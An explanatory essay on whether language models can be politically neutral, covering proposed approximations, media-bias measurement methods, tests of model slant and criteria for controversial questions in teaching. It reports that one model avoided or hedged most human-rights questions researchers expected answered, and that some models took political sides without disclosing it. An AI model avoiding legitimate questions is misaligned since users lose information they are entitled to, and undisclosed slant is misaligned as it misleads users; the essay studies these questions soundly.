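Polls, expert panels, paired prompts and approval ratings all depend on disputable choices. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop looking for one neutral reference point. A developer could instead announce the one it has chosen, let users pick another, or rely on competing models to cover the range of opinion. Fisher and colleagues defend a version of this view. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that it is neither fully attainable nor always desirable.

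### Why neutrality may be out of reach

Fisher and colleagues argue that moving a model to the middle doesn't make it neutral, because moderate views are political positions too. Staying silent isn't neutral either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Even wanting to be neutral reflects a commitment to tolerance and civility, which not everyone puts first. Neutrality is also technically difficult because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that favours neither side on average may still favour one in a particular answer.

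Neutrality can also have drawbacks. Some people want a model that expresses opinions, preferably ones they share, and may see careful neutrality as censorship. If one side's sources are less accurate, treating both sides equally may mean repeating false claims.

Philosophers had similar arguments about people and governments long before language models existed. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) takes its title from his phrase for complete objectivity, but it treats objectivity as a matter of degree. A view becomes more objective as it depends less on the position and make-up of the person who holds it, though nobody can fully escape their own standpoint. In 1973 Nagel had criticised Rawls's idea of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. He objected, in a passage quoted in Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), that this supposedly neutral position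 assumed "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path unimpeded. Someone who thinks a good life requires a devout community would not accept that position as neutral.

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Two people want different amounts of a public good, −4 and 6 on a scale, and the state can be equally far from both by supplying 1. If a third person wants exactly 1, she gets what she wants while the others are still five units away, and no amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would leave them about equally dissatisfied in proportion, but none of them wants that amount.

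The example shows that a policy can rarely satisfy everyone equally, but it is less convincing as evidence that the state favours the third person. The average of the three wishes is also 1, so a state that gave everyone's wishes equal weight could supply that amount, and she would be lucky to be in the middle.

### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers usually discuss neutrality as a duty of the state towards its citizens' different ideas of a good life. Patten distinguishes three versions:

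- Neutrality of aim forbids the state to adopt a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful.
- Neutrality of justification forbids it to base a policy on a judgement about the value of a particular way of life.
- Neutrality of effect forbids policies that make one way of life more successful, relative to some baseline, unless the state helps its rivals to the same degree.

Patten thinks that neutrality of aims and neutrality of justification permit too much. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, and they take no view on whether the religion is true. The policy plainly isn't neutral, even though their reasons are. Neutrality of effect permits too little, because almost everything violates it. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring ways of life to keep their followers, and few liberals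 think the state owes those ways of life compensation.

Raz is the best-known critic of political neutrality. In *The morality of freedom* (1986), he discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa quotes, about two quarrelling children who each ask their father for support. If the father stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Raz concludes that acting neutrally can be unfair.

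In another example, Uruguay has no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia, which are at war, but could supply something that only one of them lacks. If withholding the goods counts as hindering that country, Uruguay must start supplying them to be neutral. But starting to supply one side during a war would ordinarily count as a breach of neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral therefore depends on the baseline for judging what helps or hinders. Iwasa attributes to Raz the stronger claim that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

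Fisher and colleagues read the same book more hopefully. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and argue that developers should therefore try to approximate it, whereas Iwasa reads him as denying that even approximation is possible. Raz's heading, "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", fits the hopeful reading slightly better, because it rules out only strict neutrality. But measuring degrees of neutrality also requires a baseline. The invented model that favours the car charge in 60% of its answers is 5 points from web text and 20 points from the specialists, so how close it is to neutral depends on the baseline chosen.

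Work on AI has made only limited use of the distinction between kinds of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites Rawls's view that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold together, and that trying to achieve neutral effects is futile. Fisher and colleagues add that outsiders can't fully discern a decision-maker's intentions and that a decision's consequences are uncertain, which makes neutrality of aim or effect hard to verify.

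Dai and Xiao compare neutrality with fairness in prediction. A theorem there shows that if an outcome is more common in one group than another, no imperfect predictor can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. However, they cite research on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying conflicting definitions once small differences were allowed. They want developers to keep conflicting measures, because each represents a different moral view, and to decide how much inconsistency is acceptable. Coming close is harder with the car charge, because even the best compromise between its four reference points missed two of them by 17.5 points.

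### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the models people can use.

| Level | Approximation | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss the car charge | It may withhold information people need |
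| Answer | Avoidance | Asked how much to spend on schools, the model gives the ages of the pupils | Users get frustrated, and a stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out each reasonable view of the charge | Answers get long, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives an opinion and labels its slant | The opinion can still influence people |
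| System | Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and California get the same help with registering to vote | The model ignores personal details that may be relevant |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model gives liberals the case for gun control and conservatives the case against | Users may become more fixed in their views |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes its bias tests and system prompt | The bias remains |
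| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different known slants | Models contradict each other, and some views may lack the money to compete |

A developer can't adopt all eight kinds of neutrality, because uniform neutrality requires a model to give a liberal and a conservative roughly the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires different answers. The name "reflective neutrality" comes from therapists who stay neutral by repeating a patient's thought back. The comparison is weak because a model that lists the benefits of gun control to a supporter adds new arguments for the supporter's view, which a therapist repeating a thought doesn't do.

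Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing among the approximations for a single answer with either a fixed decision tree or a process in which people vote on the responses they prefer. The first step in their example tree is to determine whether the user wants information or an opinion. For opinions, the next steps are to check whether people commonly debate several views and whether a balanced overview is feasible. A question about gun control passes both tests, so the model describes the main views. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers, so the model avoids it. A tree is easy to inspect but rigid. Voting handles unusual questions better, but the majority's preferences may override everyone else's.

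### How models behaved

Fisher and colleagues tested which approximations models from 2024 and early 2025 already used. They decided in advance how a model should handle each type of question, such as answering factual questions about voting directly and refusing harmful political requests. GPT-4o then classified the responses.

| Model | Answered voting questions directly | Answered human rights questions directly | Refused harmful requests |
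|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% | 8.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.9% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

The models differed widely on human rights. The researchers turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions, which they thought a model should simply answer. Claude instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Whether this was too cautious depends on whether the researchers are right that these rights need no balancing, and they describe their choices of desired behaviour as subjective.

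R1 complied with fewer harmful requests than its low refusal rate suggests, because it also avoided 66.7% of them. On ordinary political opinions, such as propositions from the Political Compass Test, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8% of its answers, and Llama did so in 8.1%.

GPT-4o performed best overall, but it had classified its own answers as well as the other models'. Two people checked 15 outputs from each dataset, and the agreement rate was only 75%, so small differences between models mean little. The test also covered only single answers, and it doesn't show whether publishing a model's biases helps users or whether a variety of slanted models would leave the public better informed.

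### What a developer would have to declare

Disclosure could begin with the training data, which Ceron and colleagues want developers to document rather than balance. People could then decide whether a model suits their purpose, and policymakers might require developers to explain how they chose the text. But documenting the data doesn't show what the developer wanted the finished model to do.

Fisher and colleagues propose adding a "Political Nutrition Label" for the model itself. It might show separate leanings on economic questions, social questions and attitudes to the establishment, and describe the teams that trained and tested the model. Each country and language would need its own label, and the designers would still have to decide where the centre of each scale lies. Governments could make labels compulsory, but a ruling party might abuse this, for instance by requiring a rating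 of how far each model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent but would usually depend on voluntary cooperation.

Outsiders can check a declared reference point only if it is specific enough to turn out false. "Our model aims for balance" is too vague. A developer might instead promise that, when users ask whether the city should introduce the car charge, the share of answers in favour will be within five percentage points of the share of the city's adults who support it in a named poll.

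This promise specifies a population, a source and a tolerance. It covers only the opinion the model states, so the developer would need separate promises about which arguments the model includes and how well it helps each side. The developer would also have to publish the wording of the questions, the model version, the temperature and the rule for classifying answers, since changing any of these can change the result, and say when it will update the target, because public opinion changes.

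The tolerance determines how many answers a test needs. If the poll puts support at 45%, the promise allows the model anything from 40% to 50%. A test of 1,000 independent answers has a margin of error of about three points, ignoring any error in the poll. A result of 54% would be good evidence that the developer had broken its promise, but a model within the promised range could produce 52% by chance. With 100 answers, the margin would be about ten points, too wide to test a five-point tolerance.

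Declaring a model's reference point is more useful for holding its developer to account than for protecting readers from the model's influence. People may read a prominent notice of the kind the FTC proposes and still be swayed. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that models can influence political decisions even when users know about the bias.

### Some departures are still worse than others

Some slants are more acceptable than others, even though perfect neutrality is impossible. Patten argues that a state can have good reasons to be neutral even if those reasons aren't neutral themselves. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. In his own theory, the state should be neutral because people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values. He openly treats this as a liberal value, so Nagel's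 objection to Rawls doesn't undermine his theory. On this view, neutrality is a serious consideration, but others can sometimes outweigh it.

Patten also proposes comparing how a state treats people, rather than its intentions or the eventual effects. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25% treats the two unequally, whatever its reasons and even if neither way of life becomes less popular.

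People who disagree about the right reference point for the car charge can still agree that some models are worse than others. The four reference points run from 45% to 80%. A model that favours the charge in 95% of its answers is further from all four than one that favours it in 80%, so retraining it from 95% to 80% is an improvement by all four standards. Moving closer to one reference point means moving away from another only between 45% and 80%. The impossibility argument is strong within that range, but it doesn't justify leaving a model outside it.

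### Defaults and partisan models

Even if users could choose a reference point, the developer would still have to choose a default for those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues did not test how many people would change such a setting. People with firm political views seem the most likely to look for it, so the default would most influence people who are less sure what they think.

Users who did change it might choose a model that agrees with them over a balanced one. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. The experiments on sycophantic chatbots suggest that such models could make users' opinions more extreme.

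A market of different models would let people compare several slants. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from the "marketplace of ideas", which they trace to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 argument that the best ideas win through competition. They thought no such market had emerged yet for AI, because most models leaned liberal. To encourage one, they suggest a voluntary code of conduct and government policies that promote competition, though the US Constitution's protection of companies' speech limits what governments there can require.

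One definition of neutrality through diversity is Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k, meaning that the models' answers to a question x vary by more than a threshold k. Variance alone is a poor guide to balance. Three models whose answers favour a car charge 60%, 80% and 100% of the time have a higher variance than three whose answers favour it 35%, 50% and 65% of the time, although every model in the first group favours the charge more often than not. The measure also ignores how many people use each model, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one.

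Even a perfectly balanced market could divide the public. If half of all users had a model that always supported the charge and the other half had one that always opposed it, both sides would be equally represented overall, but people who used only one model would never hear the other case. People's preference for agreeable models makes this plausible. On the other hand, readers in the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated answers more highly when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. Those readers didn't know which model had written each answer. In a market of openly partisan models they would know, and might choose a model by its label before reading its answers.

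## What media-bias research found about locating the centre

Calling a chatbot left or right of centre requires a centre to measure from. Researchers who study newspapers and television have long been looking for one. *The Balanced US Press* (Puglisi and Snyder, 2015) describes a common approach, which is to compare the words of news outlets with those of politicians. Politicians' recorded votes indicate where they stand, so researchers don't have to judge for themselves how left-wing an article is.

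### Placing news outlets among legislators

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, compared news outlets with members of Congress by the think tanks they cited. They counted how often members of Congress cited each of 200 think tanks and pressure groups between 1993 and 2002, then counted citations of the same groups in the news stories of 20 American outlets. They left out editorials, citations that only criticised a group, and citations that gave it a label such as "conservative".

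Each legislator already had a score from 0 to 100 for how often they voted as Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, wanted. The average Republican had a score of 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3. In the model, the probability that a legislator with score x cites think tank j is

exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / (sum over all think tanks k of exp(aₖ + bₖx))

Here aⱼ is the think tank's general appeal, and bⱼ is how much that appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. The same formula applies to a news outlet, except that its score, c, is unknown. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that make the actual citations most probable.

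For example, the estimate of b was 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the more conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), so each extra point on the ADA scale multiplies the odds of citing Brookings instead of AEI by exp(0.012). If the average Republican cited the two equally often, the average Democrat, who scores 68.2 points higher, would cite Brookings about 2.3 times as often as AEI. An outlet that cited Brookings 1.5 times as often as AEI would then resemble a legislator with a score of 50.

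The outlets' scores ran from 35.4 for the Washington Times to 85.1 for the news pages of the Wall Street Journal. The New York Times scored 73.7, almost the same as the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. All but one outlet fell between the average Republican and the average Democrat.

### Where the zero came from

These scores don't include a centre, and no number of citations could supply one. Subtracting any constant k from every score makes no difference to the model, because

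aⱼ + bⱼx = (aⱼ + bⱼk) + bⱼ(x − k)

A change in the a's offsets the change in the scores, so the predicted citations stay the same. This also answers the linguist Mark Liberman's objection, in *Linguistics, politics, mathematics* (2005), that the model makes a legislator with a score of 0 indifferent to a think tank's politics because b is multiplied by zero. But aⱼ can absorb that legislator's political preferences, so it doesn't matter where the scale starts.

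Groseclose and Milyo therefore had to choose a centre separately, which they call "a little more arbitrary" than placing the outlets. They averaged the scores of the House and Senate from 1995 to 1999, after weighting senators by their states' populations and adding imaginary, very liberal legislators for Washington, D.C. The result, 50.1, was their estimate of the centrist American voter's score, and 18 of the 20 outlets were to its left.

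Groseclose and Milyo also tried other centres. Using the Congresses of 1975 to 1994 gave 54.0, which still put 18 outlets left of centre. Using medians gave 40.6 for the House and 58.2 for the Senate, almost 18 points apart. They took the midpoint, 49.4, as support for their original figure. But few legislators scored near it. In 1999, only three of the 100 senators had scores between 33 and 67.

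The table shows how far some of the outlets are from three of these centres. Positive numbers are to the left.

| Outlet | ADA score | From the estimated voter (50.1) | From the House median (40.6) | From the Senate median (58.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Times | 35.4 | −14.7 | −5.2 | −22.8 |
| Fox News, Special Report | 39.7 | −10.4 | −0.9 | −18.5 |
| PBS NewsHour | 55.8 | +5.7 | +15.2 | −2.4 |
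| ABC World News Tonight | 61.0 | +10.9 | +20.4 | +2.8 |
| NPR Morning Edition | 66.3 | +16.2 | +25.7 | +8.1 |
| New York Times | 73.7 | +23.6 | +33.1 | +15.5 |

Fox's programme is almost exactly central by the standard of the House and far to the right by that of the Senate. NewsHour is left of the House's centre but right of the Senate's. The order of the outlets and the gaps between them stay the same whichever centre is used.

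A ranking of the *most centrist* outlets is less stable, because it depends on each outlet's distance from the chosen centre. When Groseclose and Milyo moved the centre from 50.1 to the 1975–1994 figure, Fox's programme fell from fifth most centrist to fifteenth. They also accept that nearly all the outlets might be right of centre by world standards.

The centre of a legislature also moves at elections. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, points out that outlets would have to change whom they cite after a major congressional election to remain "unbiased". An outlet with a constant score of 52 would have been two points to the right of the 1975–1994 centre and two points to the left of the later one.

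Groseclose later measured bias from a different centre. In his 2011 book *Left Turn*, he argued that the media had pulled voters to the left, and that without this influence the average American would be at about 25 instead of 50. From that point, even the Washington Times leans left. Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, object that he treats only the media as a distorting influence, though schools, churches and the public relations industry also affect opinion. They also doubt his formula, which makes public opinion a weighted average of people's "natural" views and the media's. One experiment he relied on implied a weight for the media of more than 1, which makes no sense for a weighted average.

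### The dispute over citations

Most of the published criticism concerns a different assumption, that reporters and politicians choose which think tanks to cite in the same way. The law professor Orin Kerr argues in *Why Do Politicians Cite Think Tanks?* that politicians cite think tanks to persuade, so they pick the most respectable source that agrees with them, while journalists cite think tanks to inform and look for the range of reasonable views.

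Nyhan explains how such differences could create an apparent lean. If reporters want technical experts more than politicians do, and more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist think tanks, reporters will cite those think tanks more often than politicians do, whatever the reporters' own politics. Conservative groups may also put more effort into lobbying Congress than into seeking press coverage.

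A small difference of this kind can have a large effect on an outlet's score. In the two-think-tank example, suppose that reporters at the outlet with a score of 50 find Brookings 20% more useful for reasons unrelated to politics. They will cite it 1.8 times as often as its rival, and the outlet's score will rise to 65. With many think tanks, the distortion would depend on how strongly their usefulness to reporters correlates with how liberal they are.

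Groseclose and Milyo anticipated this objection. They added three rough measures of scholarly quality to the model: whether a group invites the public to join, whether its staff have titles such as "fellow", and whether its headquarters are away from K Street, the Washington street known for lobbyists. The average score changed by less than three points. Nyhan replies that some conservative groups have copied the outward signs of scholarship. The Family Research Council, a Christian pressure group, is in the same category as the RAND Corporation on the first two measures. The test is therefore weak evidence that quality doesn't matter.

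They have a better reply to the complaint that the list of think tanks was lopsided. Including too many conservative groups would raise the number of conservative citations by both reporters and legislators, so it would not necessarily shift one relative to the other. They compare this to estimating how arm length varies with height, which doesn't require equal numbers of tall and short people. *More on Gloseclose and Milyo* (2005), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, accepts this reply but objects that reporters usually cite think tanks as authorities, while advocacy groups are often part of the news.

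In *My Response to Prof. Kerr's Reply to My Response*, Groseclose argued that journalists would sound like the representative for Berkeley, California, and score about 100, if they wanted only to persuade, and would score 50 if they wanted only to inform in a centrist way. Their actual average of about 65 suggested to him that they put roughly two thirds of the weight on informing. Kerr replied in *Assumptions Built into the Proof of Media Bias* (2011) that this only made him more sceptical. Groseclose had assumed that a journalist who just wants to inform would score 50, which is the point in dispute.

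Groseclose and Milyo's most interesting defence of their zero relies on the choice of debate moderators rather than on citations. Three of the four debate moderators in the 2004 presidential campaign came from the outlets they had found most centrist. They ask why John Kerry's campaign agreed to these moderators if the outlets were really conservative. This is an argument from approval by both sides, much like Stray's, though campaigns may accept a moderator for many reasons.

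These objections mostly concern where the centre of the scale lies. If reporters everywhere prefer the same experts, every outlet's score shifts left by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. Two other problems could also affect the ranking. Groseclose and Milyo used more than a decade of CBS Evening News but only four months of the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, in early 2002. Nyhan notes that the response to the September 11 attacks dominated the news then. A story that quoted a Bush official and then Amnesty International would count only as a citation of Amnesty, and so could look liberal.

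The political scientist John Gasper reanalysed the data over four-year periods. According to Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo measure of media bias*, he found that outlets looked liberal in the early 1990s but conservative by the start of the next decade. VoxEU's *Fair and balanced after all* adds that the liberal bias in his analysis essentially disappears without one pressure group, the National Taxpayers Union. A conclusion about the whole American press should not depend so heavily on this group, which legislators had cited 566 times, more than any other, and the media only 63 times.

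### Newspapers' phrases and their readers

Nyhan recommends starting instead from the method that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They compared phrases rather than citations. Republicans in Congress in 2005 tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". Andrew Gelman's *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (2011) gives another example: for Social Security, Republicans said "personal accounts" and Democrats said "private accounts".

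Gentzkow and Shapiro first found the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished the two parties' speeches. For each phrase p, they then fitted a line to show how its frequency changed with a legislator's ideology, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the legislator's constituency. The line has an intercept aₚ and a slope bₚ. If fₚ is the phrase's frequency in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

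slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

A newspaper's slant is the Bush vote share that best predicts its language. Suppose, using invented numbers and a single phrase, that legislators from constituencies where Bush won 40% of the vote say "death tax" in 20% of their references to the estate tax, and those from constituencies where he won 60% say it in 80%. A newspaper that uses the phrase in 35% of its references would have a slant of 45%.

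They used the index to study why newspapers differ in slant. They found that readers strongly preferred news that matched their own politics and that newspapers responded to this preference. Readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. Readers therefore seem to matter more than owners, but they don't fully determine a newspaper's language, since most of the variation remained unexplained.

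On average, the newspapers' slant was also close to the level that would have earned them the most money. The most profitable slant depends on a newspaper's potential buyers, so competition doesn't necessarily move newspapers towards the political centre. A newspaper in a liberal city and one in a conservative county could each have the most profitable slant for its market and still be far apart politically. People who never buy a newspaper have little influence on the slant of either. Nyhan notes that Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves refuse to treat their index as a measure of departure from "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

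Groseclose and Milyo describe a theory from the economist James Hamilton, who argued that advertisers pay extra to reach young women because these women often make their household's buying decisions and easily turn to other activities. Young women are also more liberal than average, so an outlet might lean left to make money. A market's centre can therefore give some customers more weight than others, much as a corpus gives more weight to prolific writers.

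A company with one chatbot for the whole country can't suit each town as a local newspaper can. If it followed the same incentives, it might aim for the average paying customer or let the chatbot agree with each user, but neither approach would put the chatbot at the centre of the population.

When voters and newspapers take positions on the same question, researchers can use the votes to locate the centre directly. Puglisi and Snyder compared newspapers' positions on ballot propositions with the votes cast on them, and found that the average newspaper was close to the median voter in its state. Groseclose and Milyo excluded editorials, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows how much an overall judgement of the press can depend on which content and which centre researchers choose.

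### Asking readers to judge the articles

Ceren Budak, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao took a more direct approach in *Fair and Balanced?* (2016). They used machine learning to pick out the 14% of stories about politics from 803,146 that 15 American outlets published over a year. They then recruited 749 people online to classify 10,502 of those political stories by topic and by how favourable they were to Democrats and to Republicans.

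The order of the outlets was consistent with earlier research, but the outlets were much more alike than people generally believe. Apart from coverage of scandals, most political stories favoured neither party. Outlets showed a lean mainly by criticising one party more than the other, rather than praising the party they preferred.

The methods give different distances partly because they count different things. A phrase index counts only the terms that divide the parties most. Someone who reads the whole article may find one loaded phrase among many neutral sentences. A difference that is large on the index can therefore seem small to readers.

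The zero also means something different here, because it represents coverage that is no kinder to one party than to the other. Groseclose and Milyo explain why that can be the wrong target. A newspaper that ran equal numbers of good and bad stories about the economy under President Clinton would be balanced in this sense, but unfair to him if the economy was better than average. Human judges also bring their own politics, as the hostile media effect shows, so their average rating depends on who they are.

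Groseclose and Milyo's own definition has a related weakness, which they acknowledge. Suppose most of the facts about free trade favour it, but moderates in Congress oppose it. An unbiased journalist, under this definition, would have to report more facts against free trade than for it. Groseclose and Milyo suggest that reporting a representative selection of the facts may be the better ideal, but doubt that anyone could list all the relevant facts. They invite readers who think bias means inaccuracy to call their measure "slant" instead.

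### The same methods applied to language models

Rozado applied the phrase method to language models in a 2025 study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He tested 20 conversational models, six base models, and two models trained to lean left or right, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

He selected the 1,000 two-word terms most typical of each party in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022. The Democratic terms included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones included "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, for a total of 5,160 texts per model.

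Rozado then compared how often each term appeared in a model's texts and in each party's speeches. He used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

All 20 conversational models had negative scores, which means their language was closer to the Democrats'. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean.

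A score of zero means that a model's vocabulary is equally far from the two parties' speeches, not that its recommendations are centrist or its language is typical of Americans. Rozado suggests that terms favoured by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English. RightwingGPT provides some support for this, since it used Republican terms only slightly more than Democratic ones despite its training. If ordinary English has a negative score, a model that writes ordinary English will appear to lean left. The choice of terms may also affect the scores, because Rozado discarded any that were rare in the New York Times.

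To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right. This is good evidence that the method can order outlets from left to right. The correlation can't validate the zero point, because adding the same number to every score would leave it at 0.80. The ratings also aren't entirely independent of earlier research, since AllSides takes Groseclose's findings into account.

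Nyhan shows how fragile such comparisons can be with only a few outlets. Groseclose had defended his scores by saying they agreed with Gentzkow and Shapiro's. For the six outlets that both studies covered, the correlation was only 0.36. Without the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose thought their program had misclassified, it rose to 0.94. Leaving out the Washington Times instead reversed it, to −0.90. Rozado's result is much harder to overturn by removing one outlet, because it covers 48.

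He also used three other methods, each with its own zero:

- GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, so the zero was that model's idea of a centrist policy.
- The same model rated how positively each text described its subject. Here zero bias meant equal warmth towards public figures on the left and right, whatever their records.
- Three political questionnaires placed the models on scales whose centres the questionnaires' designers had chosen.

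Conversational models leaned left by all three methods. Base models also leaned slightly left by the first two but were close to the centre on the questionnaires. The agreement about conversational models makes it less likely that their lean comes from one misplaced centre, though several methods could share a mistake.

Rozado then combined the four methods into one ranking. He standardised each method's results by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then averaged each model's four standardised scores. Subtracting the average removes the original zero, so a combined score of zero describes a model that is typical of those he tested. Evidence that the whole group leans left has to come from each method's original results.

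Even the order of models can change with the method. Rozado ranked two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as the most biased conversational models and xAI's Grok as the second least biased. Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw much less slant in Google's models than in xAI's. The studies tested different versions, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in the models. But vocabulary and readers' impressions are also different measures, and a company could improve on one without improving on the other.

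### Using a scale without a centre

Developers can still learn a lot from relative measurements. If a new version of a chatbot uses more Republican terms than the old one when it answers the same questions, its language has moved closer to that of Republicans, wherever the centre is. The same method can compare two companies' models, or show whether post-training changed a base model's slant. These comparisons are most convincing when several methods agree, as they broadly do about the left-to-right order of American news outlets.

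Calling one of those models neutral also requires choosing whose midpoint counts as the centre. A legislature's midpoint depends on who won the last election and how the two chambers are combined. A readership's midpoint reflects the people who pay for the news, while a population's also includes people who never read it. Groseclose and Milyo could estimate each outlet's position to within a few points on their scale, but switching between the House and Senate medians would have moved the centre by almost 18 points.

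## Deciding which questions have more than one side

Even a political centre that everyone accepted would be the wrong standard for a question with a known answer. Few people want a chatbot to decide whether vaccines cause autism by finding the midpoint between two parties. Many therefore favour following the evidence on questions of fact and balancing the sides on questions of value. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of biased writing, gives the usual reason, which is that presenting both sides suits opinions, which have no objectively correct answer, but misleads readers when journalists do it with facts. Stray and colleagues restricted their approval test to questions of value.

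The rule uses expert judgement as the reference point for questions of fact, and public opinion, even-handedness or equal approval for questions of value. It handles easy cases well. But people who used to disagree about the reference point can now disagree about how to classify the question, with just as much at stake. If opponents of the car charge get "the charge is unfair to the poor" classified as a fact, the chatbot will state it as one without giving the other side.

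The rule also assumes that factual questions have settled answers and value questions don't. *The Logic of Modern Education and the Principle of Controversiality* (Rucker, 2021) gives counterexamples to both. Palaeontologists still argue about what killed the dinosaurs, which is a question of fact. Whether it is wrong to murder an elderly woman and spend her money at the cinema is a question of value with a settled answer, so there is no need to present the other side.

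### What teachers should treat as controversial

Teachers face the same problem, and philosophers of education have argued about it for more than forty years. They distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which explains the competing positions without that aim. They have proposed three main criteria for deciding which questions call for which approach.

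Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if a substantial number of people disagree about it. Its advantage is that nobody has to judge whose opinions are reasonable, and a pollster can check the result. German civic education has used a similar principle since a 1976 conference in Beutelsbach. According to a participant's summary, which became known as the Beutelsbach Consensus, teachers should present as controversial whatever is controversial in politics and scholarship.

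In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden rejected the behavioural criterion, which counts a question as controversial if people disagree about it. As Anders and Shudak (2016) recount in *Criteria for Controversy*, he noted that children argue about capital cities, and he feared that the criterion would reduce truth to whatever some group regards as true. Michael Hand, in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), thinks this example shows only that Dearden was arguing about the word "controversial". But he agrees that many public disputes concern questions with well-established answers, and adds that other questions have several defensible answers but are too remote from most people's concerns for anyone to argue about them.

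The behavioural criterion also needs a threshold for how much of the public must hold the minority view before a question counts as open. In recent years *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a survey by Yale and George Mason universities, has found that about 60% of Americans think global warming is mostly caused by humans and just under 30% think it is mostly natural. The cause of global warming would therefore count as open if the threshold were a fifth, but settled if it were a third.

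Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights, don't entail an answer. A teacher may say that slavery is wrong, even if some students disagree, but should take no side on how people ought to live their private lives. The criterion is attractive because citizens who disagree about the good life all have to live under the same state, so its schools shouldn't promote one group's answer. A company whose chatbot serves people of every outlook might adopt it for similar reasons.

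Hand replies that a teacher may recommend things that a state may not enforce. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to an earlier article by Hand, gives the example that the state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but schools can sensibly encourage it. Anders and Shudak object that the criterion's results change with public morality. Divorce was once clearly wrong by this standard, then controversial, and is now clearly acceptable. A defender could answer that the divorce example concerns only prevailing morality, and that basic rights are a more stable standard.

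Public reason liberals offer a more developed version of the political argument. They want the state to act on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) argues that their position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when it tries to avoid them.

Hand defends Dearden's alternative, the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". The criterion applies to questions of both fact and value. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand sorts moral standards into justified ones (keep your promises), controversial ones (do not eat meat) and unjustified ones (do not engage in homosexual acts). He thinks teachers should argue for the justified standards and against the unjustified ones. Tes' *Some topics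 are not open to debate* reports his complaint that teachers were mistakenly treating even bullying as controversial.

His argument starts from the claim that education should above all make people rational. A teacher who stays neutral despite decisive evidence implies that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies belief. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, reason alone won't lead pupils to a particular answer, so a teacher who tries to instil one has to use some other means.

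### Replies to Hand

Warnick and Smith doubt that a teacher's neutrality leads pupils to think a question has no answer. Pupils don't think that a maths problem has no answer just because the teacher sets it without giving one. Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, gives the reasons and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong.

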